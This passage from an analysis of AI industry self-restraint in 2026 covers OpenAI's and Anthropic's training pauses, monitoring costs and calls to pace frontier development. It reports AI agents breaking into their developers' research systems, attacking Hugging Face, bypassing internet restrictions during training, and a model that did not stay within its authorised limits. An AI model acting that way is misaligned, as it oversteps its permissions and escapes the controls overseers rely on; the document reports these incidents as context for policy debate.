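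OpenAI agreed, calling this a short-term step towards wider release. It was under no order to do so, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Spencer Fane argues that the threat of an order like Lutnick's makes the voluntary system coercive in practice, and OpenAI's restricted launch is consistent with that. OpenAI may also have thought the precaution sensible, or wanted good relations with officials who were still writing the rules for future releases.

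### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's first pause began in July, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down a service used for training on 20 July, when it discovered that agents had compromised its own research systems. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

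OpenAI announced the measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Much of the pause concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | Varied from run to run | A limited, more secure way of running code, restored fairly quickly | Each type of work had to meet new security rules |
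| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Other research and training | Time to strengthen the training environments and extend monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence that the model would behave as intended |

OpenAI stressed in a separate post that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Fortune (2026) still called it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The restart date for the largest run comes from a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026).

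OpenAI said that the new security rules had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it did not put a figure on either. Its use of computer chips gives a rough idea. Help Net Security reports that in the week after the August restrictions, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by about 59 per cent. Chips for other models rose by about 17 per cent, which offset most of the decline. If *a* is the share of chips that Astra-class models had before, then

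part of the decline offset = 0.17 × (1 − *a*) ÷ (0.59 × *a*)

"Most" means between half and all, so *a* was between 22 and 37 per cent. If these two groups account for all the chips, OpenAI's total use fell by no more than about 11 per cent. OpenAI delayed its most advanced work, but it did not have to leave many expensive computers idle because it could use them for other work. A ban on all training above some level might leave a company with fewer other uses for its computers.

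OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Whatever its other effects, the pause did not keep OpenAI from releasing its flagship model at the end of the summer. The new monitoring is a more lasting burden: OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it monitors.

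Some of this was self-interest, since a company whose agents have broken into its own systems would want to secure them even if it cared about nobody else. The hold on the largest run is better evidence of conviction, because OpenAI wanted to know more about how the model would behave, as well as whether its computers were secure. It also said that it needed safeguards beyond those in its existing framework, so it was doing more than following its own rules.

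It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was coerced. No government had ordered it to stop training, but it had reason to fear such an order after Anthropic's experience in June. The European Commission had also just gained its power to fine developers. Companies can restrain themselves voluntarily to avoid being compelled, as biotechnology companies did in 1977.

Outsiders had little chance to check any of this. OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it ended, and also supplied the figures on its chips. Unlike the biologists of 1974, an AI company can keep training in secret and still profit from the model later. In September, OpenAI itself argued in *Research acceleration* (2026) that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories.

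### Anthropic's partial halt and OpenAI's second pause

Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after the break-ins by its own models. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises its tasks.

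The halt covered only part of Anthropic's training and did not stop it releasing models. It launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Still, Anthropic went beyond its February policy, which did not promise a halt in these circumstances. It had argued that it could not commit to stopping alone, but it evidently could stop some kinds of training for a few weeks. The argument against pausing alone is much weaker for a short, partial halt, which gives up little of a company's lead. Anthropic also needed to prevent further break-ins to protect its reputation and legal position, so self-interest and a sincere concern for safety would each explain the halt.

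OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, the company found that an agent in training had got around its restrictions on internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and said that it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. The wording is unclear about whether all training stopped or only training in which models use tools, but the press understood it as a pause in training OpenAI's latest models. The pause did not cover less capable models.

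This pause had no fixed length. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. It is not clear whether that has happened. The condition depends on OpenAI's confidence, so an outsider could not tell when it had been met.

About a week later, OpenAI gave up something more visible, a product release. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Customers can see that a product has not appeared, though not why. OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since customers might not trust a model that exceeds its instructions with their systems. But it had no legal duty to wait and could have released the model with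 a warning.

OpenAI's main rivals kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced a new model on 30 September. These launches do not prove that either company was still training, because the models may have been finished weeks earlier. But neither company announced a halt to match OpenAI's second one. OpenAI therefore accepted some competitive disadvantage in September, which makes simple self-interest a less likely explanation than it was in July. The size of the disadvantage depends on how long the pause lasted.

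### Calls to slow down together

OpenAI described its August measures as "pacing" its development. Fortune noted that the word echoed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public letter that leading safety experts had signed after the July attack. The letter called for countries, apparently the United States and China, to coordinate the pace of AI. Employees at AI companies supported it. Like the two employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, they were asking for something that could cost their employers money, but a coordinated slowdown is less of a sacrifice for a company than pausing alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wanted to start building tools to coordinate "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries".

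On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies.
2. The companies would coordinate how fast they develop more capable models.
3. Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post committed xAI to little, as did his signature on the 2023 pause letter.

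Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, implying in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. This gives him some support, since it suggests that a company can hold back a dangerous model without waiting for its rivals. But he was defending each company's right to judge its own model, and a company that is less careful or more worried about falling behind may judge differently.

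Anthropic and OpenAI can each act alone on their September promise to accept evaluators, so outsiders can hold them to it now. The other promise, a slower pace for the whole industry, depends on other companies and governments, and so far neither Amodei nor Altman has given anything up by supporting it. Their companies' temporary halts are better evidence of what they will do, because those had already delayed their work.

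Evaluators inside the companies could also make the conditional promises easier to enforce. One of Anthropic's two promises to delay depends on strong evidence about its competitors' safeguards, and the company warned that it would often lack it. Evaluators inside every leading company could supply that evidence. If even one company refused to admit them, Anthropic could still say the condition had not been met.
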